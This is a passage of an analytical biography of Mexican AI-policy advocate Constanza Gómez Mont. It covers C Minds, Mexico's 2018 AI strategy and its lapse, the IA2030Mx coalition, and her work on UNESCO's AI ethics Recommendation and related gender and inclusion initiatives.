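# Constanza Gómez Mont, founder of C Minds and advocate for AI policy in Latin America

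## Early career and the founding of C Minds

Constanza Gómez Mont is a Mexican social entrepreneur and the founder of C Minds, an organisation that designs technology policy in Latin America and runs its own projects. Her reputation in AI policy comes mostly from two pieces of work. In 2018 C Minds and the British consultancy Oxford Insights wrote a report advising Mexico's government on a national AI strategy. In 2020 UNESCO chose her as one of 24 experts to draft its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 countries adopted in 2021. She now works mainly on AI for climate and biodiversity. Most accounts of her career are short profiles that she or her partners wrote, and they differ on basic points such as when C Minds began and whether she founded it alone.

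A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for developing, using and governing AI. A typical strategy sets priorities, such as research, skills or the use of AI in public services, and assigns tasks to ministries. It usually has no legal force, so a new government can drop it without repealing anything. Governments often get outside help to write these plans because few ministries employ many people who know the technology. An outside team can also interview companies and universities, or compare other countries' plans, faster than officials who have other duties. The drawback is that consultants have other clients and voters cannot remove them.

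Credit for the government's strategy is hard to assign. In her first-person World Economic Forum profile, *Constanza Gomez-Mont*, Gómez Mont writes that the 2018 white paper "catalyzed" the strategy. The illuminem profile *Constanza Gomez Mont* credits her with developing the strategy itself. Her wording is more careful, since the white paper was advice and the President's office issued a separate plan.

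### Training and early honours

The public record contains little about her education. The Org's *Constanza Gomez Mont*, a staff directory entry and a weak source, lists a 2016 programme at Singularity University and a climate fellowship at Yale, but no degree. Singularity University, despite its name, is a Silicon Valley company that runs courses on new technology. ITIF's *Constanza Gómez Mont*, a speaker page from a Washington think tank, dates the Yale fellowship to 2024. The World Economic Forum profile doesn't identify her first jobs. It lists fifteen years "in the development field" and consulting clients that include the World Bank, embassies and city governments, all without dates.

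The picture becomes firmer in 2017. The biography beside Gomez Mont's *Making Mexico’s government more legitimate* (2017) introduces her as an urban development specialist who looks for new ways to solve social problems in cities. It also lists three honours, again without years, so November 2017 is only the latest possible date for each:

- The World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation behind the Davos meetings, recognised her as a Global Shaper, a member of its network of city groups for young people. The Mexico City group holds a monthly discussion meeting, according to Global Shapers' *Shaper Talks CDMX*.
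- The British Council, Britain's cultural relations body, named her a Climate Champion, a title for young people who promote action on climate change.
- The British government selected her for its International Leadership Programme, which brings people it expects to become influential abroad into contact with British institutions.

The World Economic Forum profile lists a fourth honour, the Singularity University Impact Challenge, again without a date. These challenges were local contests for projects that used technology for social good. CienciaPR's *Puerto Rican student will be part of intensive program of Singularity University* reports that a doctoral student won the 2016 Puerto Rican round and received a place on the company's programme in Silicon Valley. If the Mexican contest worked the same way, Gómez Mont probably won it in or shortly before 2016, and the prize would explain her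 attendance that year.

Honours like these are given for promise and provide contacts, but they are weak evidence of achievement. The British Council title does show that she was interested in climate before the 2018 AI report.

### PIDES becomes C Minds

In 2017, C Minds went by an earlier name, "C Minds by PIDES", and in 2016 an organisation named PIDES Innovación Social was working on public projects in Mexico City. Sources differ on when C Minds was founded. In the Centre for Public Impact's 2017 page *Introducing the Finding Legitimacy regional champions*, C Minds by PIDES claimed nine years of experience, which suggests it was founded in about 2008. Gómez Mont's speaker biography for a February 2024 event, the World AI Cannes Festival's *Constanza GOMEZ MONT*, credits her with leading projects through C Minds for 17 years, which suggests about 2007. Crustdata's company-data page *About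 C Minds* gives 2009.

The two-year spread in the dates matters little. The dates suggest that C Minds counts the PIDES years as part of its own history, and that it is better understood as an older civic organisation under a new name than as a start-up from the AI boom.

Sources differ on whether Gómez Mont founded C Minds alone. She signed a November 2017 essay as "Co-founder and director of C Minds", and the biography beside it also says "co-founded". Every later profile that addresses the question calls her the founder and mentions no partner. The earlier version is closer to the events and less flattering to her, which is a reason to prefer it, though neither 2017 text names the other founder. Claudia Del Pozo, who represented C Minds with Gómez Mont that year and later directed one of its labs, is an obvious candidate, but the pages that mention Del Pozo do not call her a co-founder.

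### Mapping the buses

PIDES's best-documented project is Mapatón CDMX, a project to map Mexico City's privately run buses. A Harvard Business School case by Mitchell Weiss and Maria Fernanda Miguel, summarized on The GovLab's site, put the fleet at probably 30,000 buses, minibuses and vans, providing an estimated 14 million rides a day. In 2015 nobody had a full schedule. The city government's experimental office, Laboratorio para la Ciudad, led the project under Gabriella Gómez-Mont, who is a different person from Constanza. PIDES was the leading non-profit partner and handled logistics, according to *Mexico City, Mexico*, an entry for the Guangzhou Award, an urban innovation prize. The entry does not mention Constanza Gómez Mont, so her role in the project is unknown.

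The German Marshall Fund's *‘A Small Group of Thoughtful, Committed Citizens’* describes the mapping process. Coordinators met every week for 11 months. They first mapped 18 routes in five days with an existing research tool from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but concluded that mapping the whole city that way would cost too much. So they built a phone game in which players earned points for riding a bus route from end to end with the app running. An algorithm raised the rewards for routes nobody had yet covered. The public round lasted 17 days in January and February 2016, with prizes worth around $9,000. Ten volunteer specialists then spent three days removing duplicates and matching place names.

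Players recorded 4,110 routes, of which 2,765 earned points. After the clean-up, 709 unique routes remained, in the standard format that journey-planning apps can read. About one recording in six became a usable map line, a decent return for the money given that many of the losses were duplicates. The team published the result as an open database. The project also took 12,538 hours of work, much of it donated, according to its Guangzhou Award entry.

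The data was used, but for specialised purposes. *Insights on crowdsourcing and urban ecosystems*, a conference pitch on the website of Etalab, the French government's open-data office, reports that the data was consulted more than 10,000 times. It also reports that Centro Mario Molina, a Mexican sustainability think tank, cleaned the data again before basing a transport proposal on it.

Winning the trust of bus companies and their staff was harder, because they suspected a government scheme that would hurt their business. The organisers responded by inviting the companies to every event. In the account that the German Marshall Fund republished from an earlier civic project, Marina González Magaña, a programme coordinator at PIDES, described the process as "based 100 percent in trust".

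### The 2017 essay on legitimacy

Trust in government was also the subject of Gómez Mont's first substantial published argument. In autumn 2017 C Minds and the Centre for Public Impact, a non-profit that studies how governments work, brought 14 people from academia, industry, government and non-profit groups to a round table in Mexico City. It was the second of six such conversations around the world. The Centre for Public Impact's *#FindingLegitimacy Roundtable* (2017) summarized the discussion as three demands on government: communicate in terms people can follow, commit to fighting corruption, and deal with a public cynicism so deep that real achievements go unnoticed. The Centre published Gómez Mont's longer account, *Making Mexico’s government more legitimate* (2017), on 2 November.

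Most of the essay reports what participants said, drawing mainly on the earthquakes of that September as evidence. Civil groups had used phones and social media to reach victims faster than the state did. Residents had turned away health department staff because they distrusted them. Power came back within six hours in the capital's richer districts but took many days elsewhere. The participants saw legitimacy as a relationship between citizens and officials that had served a small elite for generations.

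The essay then criticizes the usual remedies. A new anti-corruption law can lower a government's credibility if nobody enforces it. Open data does little because people who distrust a government also distrust the figures it publishes, and few Mexicans can access or understand the data. Some participants thought certain open-government programs created only an illusion of openness. To the essay's credit, Gómez Mont published this finding even though it was awkward for C Minds, which that same year described its mission as speeding up open governance.

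Participants wanted a direction instead. One said that "there is currently no notion of where to go", and according to the essay, citizens have nothing to hold a government to without a stated vision. Participants disagreed about how bad things were. Two called the situation a malaise, not a crisis, while others wanted a radical turning point.

The reasoning has a gap, because if unenforced laws breed cynicism, an unfulfilled vision should too, and a vision is even easier to announce than a law. Gómez Mont saw the danger and closed by asking that ambitious promises "evolve into real impact", but she did not propose a way to achieve this. Fourteen invited people are also a weak basis for claims about a country. The essay does not mention AI, but the test she set in 2017 applies directly to a national AI strategy, which is a public statement of direction without legal force.

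### Agency, lab, action tank

In 2017 C Minds called itself an "impact innovation agency". *C Minds*, an undated internship notice from DRCLAS, Harvard's centre for Latin American studies, calls the organisation a "tech4impact agency" with headquarters in San Francisco and a second office in Mexico City. The interns would study AI in Mexico, possible uses of blockchain in public services, and open banking, in which banks share customers' data with other firms at the customers' request. By 2024 the label was "women-led action tank". The Paris Peace Forum's *Tech4Nature Mexico* (2025) uses the same label, which C Minds explains there by saying, "We are both strategists and implementers."

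C Minds works for clients, as an agency does, and also does the work of a think tank, which claims a public purpose and some independence. The change of label doesn't show which kind of work funds the organisation. Crustdata lists 13 employees and offices in Mexico City, Guadalajara, Mérida and Madrid.

C Minds has divided its work among labs, standing teams that each have a theme. According to Gómez Mont's account in the World Economic Forum profile, the AI for Good Policy Lab produced the 2018 report and helped found IA2030Mx, the national coalition that followed it. It also helped found fAIr Jalisco, a centre in the state of Jalisco for trying out AI in social policy.

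The second, the Eon Resilience Lab, began during the 2020 pandemic. Del Pozo directed it, according to A+ Alliance's *Claudia Del Pozo*. C Minds' *Strengthening Online Privacy and Security Guidelines Could Benefit Over 30Million Children* mentions several of its projects. In one, the lab worked with the German development agency GIZ and Mexico's foreign ministry on online sessions to teach officials about AI in public services. Another, in Uruguay, was a policy prototype, a draft rule that a few organisations try out before a government adopts it. It dealt with technologies that let companies use personal data while exposing less of it. The lab also spun out a separate organisation, the Eon Institute.

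### Who pays, and the corporate partners

C Minds appears to depend on funding for individual projects. The Harvard notice was for interns who would help write "collaboration and financing proposals", and the profiles list dozens of partners. ITIF names the Inter-American Development Bank, the British government, GIZ and the International Union for Conservation of Nature. None of these pages states funding amounts.

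*Constanza Gomez Mont*, a profile from the American think tank New America, lists Microsoft, Meta, Google and Huawei among the organisations she has served as "advisor and partner". That phrase could cover a paid contract or a shared conference panel, and the profile gives no terms or dates. Other pages give details for two of the four. Huawei works with C Minds on Tech4Nature, which uses camera traps and AI to monitor jaguars in Yucatán. Meta was the partner in the Uruguayan prototype and in a report on Latin American views of the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that the company had renamed itself after in 2021.

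The Meta projects raise the more serious question because they concern rules. Meta collects vast amounts of personal data, so it has a direct interest in what Uruguay's regulators require of companies. A partner in that position can influence which questions get studied without dictating any of the text, and an organisation of 13 people that hopes for another project has a reason to prefer guidance its partner finds acceptable. The metaverse report has a milder version of the same problem because, whatever it concluded, it treated Meta's main commercial bet as a matter for public policy.

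There is a fair case for working with companies. They have the engineers and the working systems, and a privacy rule that no company has tried may turn out to be unworkable. In Uruguay, the data protection and electronic government authorities were also partners, so the work was not a private arrangement between a firm and its adviser. C Minds also has public funders and partners, which should make it less dependent on any one company.

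C Minds discloses the relationship on its own page, which names Meta as a collaborator on both projects. It does not state there what Meta contributed or who made the final decisions on the recommendations. Those two facts would do more than any list of partners to show how independent the advice was.

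## Mexico's 2018 AI strategy and what became of it

C Minds entered national AI policy through a study for two governments. According to Zapata and Gomez-Mont (2020), in *Mexico*, a policy brief for the development bank CAF, Mexico's government decided in 2017 to open a national conversation about AI. It and the British government then commissioned a readiness study from C Minds and Oxford Insights through Britain's Prosperity Fund. García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez (2021), in *Análisis de las estrategias nacionales de inteligencia artificial en América Latina*, name only the British Embassy as the client, while the OECD (2022) names only the Mexican government. Britain probably paid for the study, since the fund was British.

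Mexican officials were in contact with the team fairly early. Tec de Monterrey's *Inteligencia artificial, lista para automatizar nuestro mundo*, an undated news item, reports that the embassy, Oxford Insights and Mexico's National Digital Strategy office attended the same policy meeting as C Minds, which still went by its 2017 name.

The brief is short, but later accounts of the initiative draw on it. Its abstract presents it as the account of the initiative's leaders, from government and civil society. The OECD lists it among the sources for its summary of the Mexican case, and UNESCO's *Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024) takes its early history from a version on the website Apolitical. Where the three agree, they therefore rest on a single account written by two participants.

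### What the report recommended

The team first mapped the main organisations in Mexican AI, from ministries to start-ups, and then interviewed experts. Cristina Martínez Pinto, who directed C Minds' AI for Good Lab, told Malta Business Weekly that they interviewed 68. García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez mention more than 60 interviews, and the brief refers to the views of more than 80 experts. The brief's figure may include people who contributed without being interviewed.

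The report, *Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico: Harnessing the AI Revolution*, made recommendations in five areas. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Mexico AI Strategy*, a summary from George Washington University, lists the main ones:

- **Governance and public services:** an AI steering group, and an Office for AI to help departments carry out the strategy.
- **Research and development:** a national AI research centre, closer ties between universities and companies, changes to intellectual property law, and a "data sandbox" in which researchers and firms could share data.
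- **Skills and education:** AI training and certificates for civil servants, more master's and doctoral programmes, and computational learning in schools.
- **Data infrastructure:** open government data, datasets that represent Mexico, and updated privacy laws.
- **Ethics and regulation:** an AI ethics council to issue guidelines and quality marks, and a review of competition law to take account of the value of data.

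Most of these recommendations would have suited almost any middle-income country in 2018. The call for representative datasets applies more directly to Mexico, since a system trained on foreign data may work badly for Mexicans. Many of the recommendations also required money or new institutions, which a government near the end of its term could not easily provide.

The report's most quoted estimate, which Zapata and Gomez-Mont repeat in the brief, is that 19% of Mexican jobs, or 9.8 million, will potentially be exposed to automation in the next 15 years. Martínez Pinto's interview gives the period as 20 years. The percentage and the count are consistent, since together they imply about 52 million jobs in total. But the brief does not explain how the estimate was made, and estimates of this kind depend heavily on the method.

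Cebreros, Heffner-Rodríguez and colleagues (2020) reached a far higher figure in *Automation Technologies and Employment at Risk*, a working paper from Mexico's central bank. They applied the researchers Frey and Osborne's estimates of each occupation's probability of automation to Mexican household survey data, and found that almost two thirds of total employment, and slightly more than half of formal employment, was at high risk. "Exposed" and "at high risk" may not mean the same thing, but a gap of more than three to one is a good reason not to base any policy on the 19%.

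### The strategy of March 2018

The Office of the President launched the strategy itself in March 2018. Mexico was the first country in Latin America to have one and the tenth in the world, by the count of Zepeda (2019), in *Fourth Industrial Revolution*. In the brief's version, it had five actions:

1. Create an AI Subcommission, led by the President's office, with official participation by industry, civil society, universities and some local governments.
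2. Identify how industry uses AI and what it needs, through an exercise run by the telecommunications industry chamber, and collect good practice within government.
3. Open the report's medium- and long-term recommendations to public consultation.
4. Support Mexican leadership on AI in international forums such as the OECD and the G20.
5. Promote continuity between administrations by working with all interested parties towards an official national AI policy.

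The actions are modest for a national strategy. They omit the research centre, the Office for AI and the ethics council, and in the fifth, the government conceded that Mexico did not yet have an official policy. The subcommission is the closest match to the report, which had recommended a steering group, and Martínez Pinto credits the report's recommendations with its creation. The strategy was probably modest partly because President Enrique Peña Nieto had less than nine months left in office and could promise little that depended on later budgets.

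It is also unclear whether a full strategy document ever existed. The OECD could not review the strategy because it was not publicly available, and relied instead on people who had helped create it. Lecture slides signed ivanvladimir cite a notice from the Presidency entitled "Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial MX 2018", so the government did announce the plan online, but that notice may have been the only document.

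According to Martínez Pinto's interview, the report was published in June 2018, three months after the strategy that it supposedly informed. Officials probably had the findings before the full text came out, because the third action in the March strategy was to consult the public on the report's recommendations. C Minds also treated the report as a "living document" that anyone could edit online, so several versions may have circulated.

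Databases have since muddled the record. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub presents the report as Mexico's national AI strategy. The OECD's online policy database lists the report among policy initiatives, under *En miras hacia una Estrategia de IA en México*. Another entry, *Mexican National AI Agenda*, covers a document that the coalition IA2030Mx wrote in 2020, but gives the strategy's five actions as its objectives. There were three separate documents:

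| Document | Date | Who produced it | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2018 report | Published June 2018, with findings probably ready by March | Oxford Insights and C Minds | Advice to the government |
| The 2018 strategy | March 2018 | Office of the President | Government plan of five actions |
| The 2020 agenda | September 2020 | IA2030Mx | Coalition's proposal, with no confirmed government adoption |

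Gómez Mont contributed mainly through the report and the agenda. The report was joint work. An OECD reference list gives E. Martinho-Truswell as its first author, and Martínez Pinto ran the C Minds lab behind it. Officials were responsible for the strategy itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain* (2018), a conference programme from the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, lists Yolanda Martínez Mancilla as National Digital Strategy Coordinator in March 2018.

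The OECD's database lists Martínez Mancilla's office, the civil service ministry and the new subcommission as responsible for the *Principles and Impact Analysis Guide for the Development and Use of Systems* (2018), which gave ethical guidance to federal bodies that used AI. The guide's risk assessment tool followed a Canadian model.

Officials made visible progress on the fourth action, international leadership. Mexico and Japan led a UN forum on science and technology in June 2018, according to UNESCO. At the forum, the Mexican delegation presented the text that became UN resolution 73/17, which urged countries to keep studying the effects of rapid technological change, particularly AI.

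### IA2030Mx and the 2020 agenda

IA2030Mx was the part of the effort that could continue after the government left office. The OECD's database lists nine founding institutions and describes it as a "citizen coalition". Zapata and Gomez-Mont count ten, and write that the government launched it in partnership with industry, civil society and universities. It may have begun as something closer to that partnership and become more of a citizen coalition once official interest faded. C Minds co-founded and co-led it.

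Its aims included turning debate about AI into action and adapting the OECD's AI principles to Mexico, according to *Creating a national lead agency for artificial intelligence* (Flores, 2025). One of its first projects was a national survey, which drew more than 1,500 responses from every state. By June 2020 more than 110 institutions were taking part.

At the end of 2019 the coalition set up six working groups, chaired by C Minds, to develop recommendations for a fuller national strategy. They covered ethics; governance and public services; research and development; skills and education; data, digital infrastructure and cybersecurity; and Mexicans abroad. The first five match almost exactly the areas of the 2018 report, which C Minds had also helped shape. Its involvement in both gave the work continuity but made the coalition less likely to question the original framework.

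The agenda appeared in September 2020, and more than 400 people contributed to it, according to UNESCO. García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez summarize its proposals together with those of the 2018 report. The short-term proposals include a review of data protection law and a chatbot to help people with government paperwork. The next step is a national AI centre with branches in the states. The long-term goal is to move Mexico from an economy of poorly paid labour to one of services based on data and knowledge. One ministry could build the chatbot in about a year, but the other proposals needed a government willing to pursue them.

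The agenda's official standing never became clear. The Mexican government included it in the material it sent to the OECD, but when the OECD asked whether it was official policy, it could not get an answer. The database still lists it as an active national strategy with a budget of €120,000 a year, which might pay for a small secretariat. According to the entry, the coalition's own board reports on progress, and the results of an evaluation are not public.

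### The new government and the brief's defence

Andrés Manuel López Obrador became president in December 2018, and much of the government's digital work stopped as priorities changed. Martínez Pinto had named turnover in federal and local government as the main challenge for any strategy. In October 2019 Zepeda wrote that nobody knew what the new president would do with the plan, and García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez found in 2021 that he had not followed up on it. His government's digital strategy for 2021–2024 contained nothing on AI. UNESCO's assessment describes that strategy as a set of guidelines for austerity and making good use of federal computer equipment.

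Gómez Mont and Enrique Zapata, by then at CAF, published their brief in June 2020, a year and a half into the López Obrador government. They begin by observing that in parts of Asia the state controls how AI is designed and used, North America leaves it mostly to companies, and Europe is building a strong regulatory framework, while Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia have yet to choose an approach. They argue that countries in these last three regions can lead, but warn that they could otherwise fall under someone else's "umbrella" and have little or no say in how AI changes their societies.

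The worry about having a foreign model imposed is reasonable, but Mexican officials chose what to borrow. The country's first study came through a British fund and a British consultancy, and its risk tool followed Canada's. Still, a strategy document gives a country little power over companies whose products are made elsewhere. The case for planning early is stronger for things a government controls, such as its own purchases, data and schools.

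The brief advises other governments to measure readiness first; build partnerships across sectors; involve other branches and levels of government; keep human rights and shared benefits central; and secure both public and private funding. Mexico's experience best supports the advice on involving the rest of government and securing funding, mostly by showing what happened without them. The plan depended on the President's office, and when the presidency changed, neither Congress nor the budget kept it going. The Mexican case gives less support to the advice on readiness and partnerships, since Mexico measured its readiness and built partnerships, but the strategy still lapsed.

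Zapata and Gómez Mont acknowledge the halt but argue that it "shouldn't overshadow the progress that has taken place". They cite Mexico's status as the first country in the region with a strategy, its "official roadmap", and a coalition they call "stronger than ever", and they recommend Mexico as a blueprint. Gómez Mont had a stake in that assessment because C Minds had co-written the report and was leading the coalition.

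### How far Mexico fell

A common reply to the brief cites Mexico's fall in Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index, but the comparison is misleading. The Wilson Center, an American think tank, reported that Mexico dropped from 22nd in 2018 to 68th in 2023, and slides from a 2025 forum held by Mexico's science ministry, Secihti, give the same fall as 46 places. UNESCO traces the 22nd place to the first edition, in 2017, which covered only the 35 countries then in the OECD, while the 2023 edition covered 193.

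A fairer comparison, limited to the countries in the first edition, is worse for Mexico. Thirteen of them ranked below it then, including Chile, Poland and Turkey, and all thirteen had overtaken it by 2023. That put Mexico last in the original group, unless one of the 21 countries that had ranked above it also fell below it.

The missing strategy explains only part of this. Mexico's 2023 score of 50.37 is the average of three parts: government (43.08), the technology sector (39.55), and infrastructure and data (68.49). The technology sector scored lowest, and no plan from the President's office would have fixed that quickly. Brazil scored 63.7 overall and Chile 61.95. Oxford Insights also has an interest here, because it is a consultancy that advises on AI strategies and it decides how much having one counts in the index.

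Mexican AI had strengths, but it lagged furthest in policy. In the 2023 Latin American AI Index, as UNESCO reports it, Mexico scored 8.33 out of 100 for strategy, against a regional average of 35.41, and 2.78 for vision and institutions, against an average of 33.68. The next edition, the Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (2024), ranked Mexico sixth in the region overall, with 51.40 points.

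IPADE, a Mexican business school, has since reported that Mexico ranks 45th in the world for AI readiness. That figure may come from a different index, so it is not good evidence of a recovery from 68th.

UNESCO's assessment is the most thorough test of the brief's claim. The National Alliance for Artificial Intelligence (ANIA), launched in the Senate in April 2023, requested it that June. A team from Centro-i, led by Elena Estavillo, did the analysis, drawing on 18 round tables and more than 250 people and organisations. It concluded that Mexico had no national digital plan or strategy, let alone one for AI. The federal budget had no lines specifically for AI. The team found Mexico stronger on privacy law, access to information and constitutional protection of human rights.

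Its main recommendations were to map the AI ecosystem, create a legal framework, design the institutions and issue a national strategy. C Minds and Oxford Insights had already mapped the ecosystem and recommended institutions and legal changes in their report six years earlier. The brief was right that Mexico came first in the region, and the coalition outlasted the government that helped start it. But by 2024 the "official roadmap" was no longer in use, and Mexico was being told to start again.

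### Policy and legislation since 2023

Congress took up the subject before the government did. In 2023 members of both chambers introduced AI bills that dealt with issues from personal data to AI-generated sexual images. A bill introduced that October proposed a Mexican Agency for the Development of Artificial Intelligence, which would write a national strategy and have a 14-member board chaired by the president. Flores's main text makes clear that the agency was only a proposal, though her summary reads as if Mexico had already founded it. UNESCO called the future of the 2023 bills uncertain and noted that some sponsors had withdrawn theirs.

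Claudia Sheinbaum, who became president in October 2024, has shown more interest in technology. Her government created an Agency for Digital Transformation and Telecommunications, though its main task is to put government paperwork online. The agency's head helped open a government forum on AI in June 2025. The science ministry used the event to present a national network for AI and high-performance computing, according to the forum's programme (Secihti, 2025). Such a network could help build the research capacity that the 2018 report called for, but it is not a strategy.

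Mexico still had no comprehensive national AI strategy in 2026, and legislation has moved slowly. In June 2025 a commission held its sixth public discussion of what a future AI law should contain (The Standard CIO, 2025). That September Eruviel Ávila, who chairs the science committee in the lower house, was still asking the national confederation of industry to help lawmakers shape a legal framework, according to Mexico Business News. The same outlet reported in January 2026 that the British Embassy, which had backed the first study some eight years earlier, had brought industry leaders together to discuss AI standards, skills and data sovereignty.

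## Work with UNESCO, the World Economic Forum and the Inter-American Development Bank

As Mexico's strategy was lapsing, Gómez Mont took on her most prominent international role. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, appointed her to the Ad Hoc Expert Group, the 24-member body that drafted its Recommendation. In a UNESCO recommendation, member states agree on norms and advise one another to put them into practice. It is not a treaty, and governments face no penalty for ignoring it.

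### How UNESCO wrote the Recommendation

UNESCO's General Conference, the meeting of all its member states, ordered the text in November 2019, to be ready for its next session in 2021. Audrey Azoulay, then Director-General, appointed the experts in March 2020, and they had begun drafting by late April (UNESCO, 2020). They worked entirely online because of the pandemic. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) came out on 15 May, after about six weeks of work.

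UNESCO consulted the public from June to August. Its *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports more than 800 responses to an online consultation, more than 500 participants in regional meetings, and about 500 more in workshops run by partners. These consultations produced over 50,000 comments. The experts finished their revision by early September, so they had about a month to handle more than 2,000 comments each. UNESCO's bioethics staff supported the group and probably sorted many of the comments.

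The revised draft then went to governments, which commented in writing and negotiated the final wording. They adopted UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) at the General Conference that November. The first sentence of the experts' draft described AI's "profound and dynamic impact" on societies, ecosystems and human lives. The adopted version describes the impacts as "positive and negative" and adds the environment to the list.

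### Poorer countries, gender and the environment

The September 2020 draft is the better guide to what the experts wanted, since governments had not yet edited it. In it, they asked for specific attention to low- and middle-income countries, which "have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate". They worried that a debate held mostly elsewhere would neglect local knowledge and values. They also wanted international cooperation so that AI strategies would not follow only national and commercial interests.

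Gómez Mont made a similar argument in her 2020 brief on Mexico, published during the consultation. Many people from poorer countries held the same view, however, and no source credits her with the passage.

The experts wrote that AI could help ecosystems only if countries had fair access to the technology, and that its environmental harms also needed attention. They defined the life cycle of an AI system as running from research to disassembly, which is broad enough to cover discarded hardware as well as the software people use.

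The draft promised a "strong emphasis" on gender equality, and the adopted Recommendation has a chapter on it. GCED Clearinghouse's *Women4Ethical AI Conference* describes the Recommendation as the only international framework with such a chapter. There is some evidence that Gómez Mont influenced this part of the text. Gabriela Ramos, then the UNESCO official in charge of social and human sciences, said that the two had worked together on bringing a gender perspective into it. She was speaking at a 2021 session of the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy, and did not say which passages came from that work.

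### Her role in the group

At the same session, Ramos confirmed that Gómez Mont was one of the 24 experts. Some profiles give her a larger role; New America, for example, writes that she "led" high-level processes such as the development of the UNESCO agreement. But the group's chair was Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, as IAEA's *Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem* and World Science Forum's *Professor Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem* confirm. Gómez Mont did not lead the group, though she may have led part of its work, such as the discussion of gender.

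In her World Economic Forum profile, Gómez Mont describes the Recommendation as "signed by 193 countries". UNESCO's 193 member states adopted it unanimously, according to UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), but they did not sign it. Because governments sign treaties, a reader could easily take "signed" to mean that the Recommendation binds them.

### Her case for inclusion

The 2021 session was about diversity in AI. The Internet Governance Forum's captions contain transcription errors but are the fullest record of her views from this period. She began by distinguishing diversity, meaning who is present, from inclusion, meaning whether an institution respects and values them. A company can therefore meet a hiring target and still lose the women it hires.

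She named sexism at work, missing parental leave and a lack of safe childcare as causes of women's absence from the field. In her view, technical training was not enough, because skills such as negotiation also affect what people earn when they enter the industry. Earlier ethics documents had usually put gender under bias and discrimination, and she praised the Recommendation for giving it a section of its own. She also warned against treating women as one group, since a plan that ignores disability, minority status or sexual orientation will help only some of them.

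Her diagnosis is convincing, but most of the remedies lie outside AI policy. For example, the officials who write an AI plan seldom control parental leave. A separate gender chapter is also easier for engineers to leave to someone else than a bias test built into their own work. Gómez Mont did not propose dropping such tests. Asked whether finance and health needed their own diversity rules, she preferred common rules for all industries, with tailored plans for groups such as women, migrants and people with disabilities. Ramos replied that health had problems of its own, since some medical technologies work less well for women.

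Gómez Mont also argued that inclusion should cover the people who use technology. Her main example was Recode, an organisation in Brazil that taught students from a poor neighbourhood to make virtual-reality videos. The students filmed a remote community that had no roads. She said the video caught the government's attention, roads were built, and local farmers could then sell their produce in the market. She gave no date or exact place, and governments rarely build roads because of a single video. Her point about language was stronger. She estimated that only about 350 of the world's roughly 6,000 languages are represented online, so most languages provide little or no text for training AI systems.

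Alice Xiang, head of AI ethics at Sony, pointed out that the people invited to any consultation are a small part of those affected, and that organisers who forget this will overestimate how sound their process was. UNESCO's consultation is an example. Gómez Mont spoke of input from "thousands of people", but UNESCO's figures add up to roughly 1,800 responses and participants. That is a respectable number for a UN text written during a pandemic, but hardly a representative sample of world opinion.

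### Women4Ethical AI

UNESCO launched Women4Ethical AI in April 2023 to help governments and companies give women an equal part in designing and using AI. It began with 17 experts from universities, companies, regulators and civil society. Ramos chaired it with Alessandra Sala of the image company Shutterstock. According to UNESCO, women made up 20% of technical staff in machine-learning companies and 12% of AI researchers.

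Both ITIF and Gómez Mont's World Economic Forum profile list her as a member of the steering committee of UNESCO's Women4Ethical AI platform. UNESCO's launch announcement names only the two chairs, so the evidence for her seat comes from those profiles, though there is no particular reason to doubt it. The Org dates her UNESCO work from April 2020, which fits the expert group but is before the platform existed. Elena Estavillo, whose think tank carried out UNESCO's assessment of Mexico, is also on the committee, according to GlobeWomen's *Elena Estavillo, CEO, Centro-I and Member, UNESCO Women4Ethical AI*.

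The platform's members share research, collect examples of good practice and promote algorithms and data that do not discriminate. According to the Hertie School, where platform member Joanna Bryson is a professor of AI ethics, the platform will also encourage girls and women to enter science and technology. It has no power over companies or governments. UNESCO set no numerical targets for the platform at the launch, which makes its effect hard to judge, and UNESCO's announcements of its work include no evaluation of the platform.

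### The World Economic Forum council

The World Economic Forum's Global Future Councils are advisory groups of outside experts, each studying one subject. Hayes reported for Carnegie Mellon University that the council on AI for Humanity was one of 40 in the term from October 2020 to September 2021, each with 20 to 30 members.

Gómez Mont's exact position on the council is uncertain. ITIF calls her a "former chair", while The Org lists her only as a member. New America writes that she "was invited to Chair" the group, which does not prove that she served as chair. None of the three gives dates. The World Economic Forum (2022) did not name a chair or mention her when it announced the council's main report in June 2022. It is therefore safer to describe her as a member, since the claim that she was chair comes from profiles.

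The report, World Economic Forum's *A Blueprint for Equity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence*, came from ten months of work. The members met monthly, interviewed people anonymously and held a workshop with another of the Forum's AI groups. They proposed that organisations plan for inclusion from the start, at two levels:

- **The AI life cycle:** the teams responsible for each stage of development should look for the ways in which that stage can exclude people, and follow the good practice suggested for it.
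- **The wider ecosystem:** companies and public bodies should also deal with the conditions around a project, including who takes part in decisions about it.

The second level exists because a team can't fix everything from inside a project. Developers of a hiring tool can test it on women's applications, for instance, but they can't control who had the chance to study computing. Contributors also wanted communities to have a real part in decisions, and Julia Arnott-Neenee of PeopleForPeople_NZ dismissed engagement that merely ticks a box.

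All this is close to what Gómez Mont had argued at the Internet Governance Forum a few months earlier. But the ideas were common in the field and the blueprint was a collective work, so the resemblance is weak evidence of her influence. The blueprint is also voluntary guidance. The World Economic Forum's announcement warned companies of financial and reputational harm if they neglected inclusion, but such a report can apply little pressure beyond that.

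### fAIr LAC and the eye clinics of Jalisco

The Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to governments in Latin America and the Caribbean, promotes responsible AI there through its fAIr LAC programme. Gómez Mont helped develop the programme, according to her World Economic Forum profile, and The Org lists her as an adviser on strategy and ethics. An OECD directory from February 2020 describes fAIr LAC as the region's first public-private alliance for this purpose and lists Cristina Pombo of the Bank as its leader.

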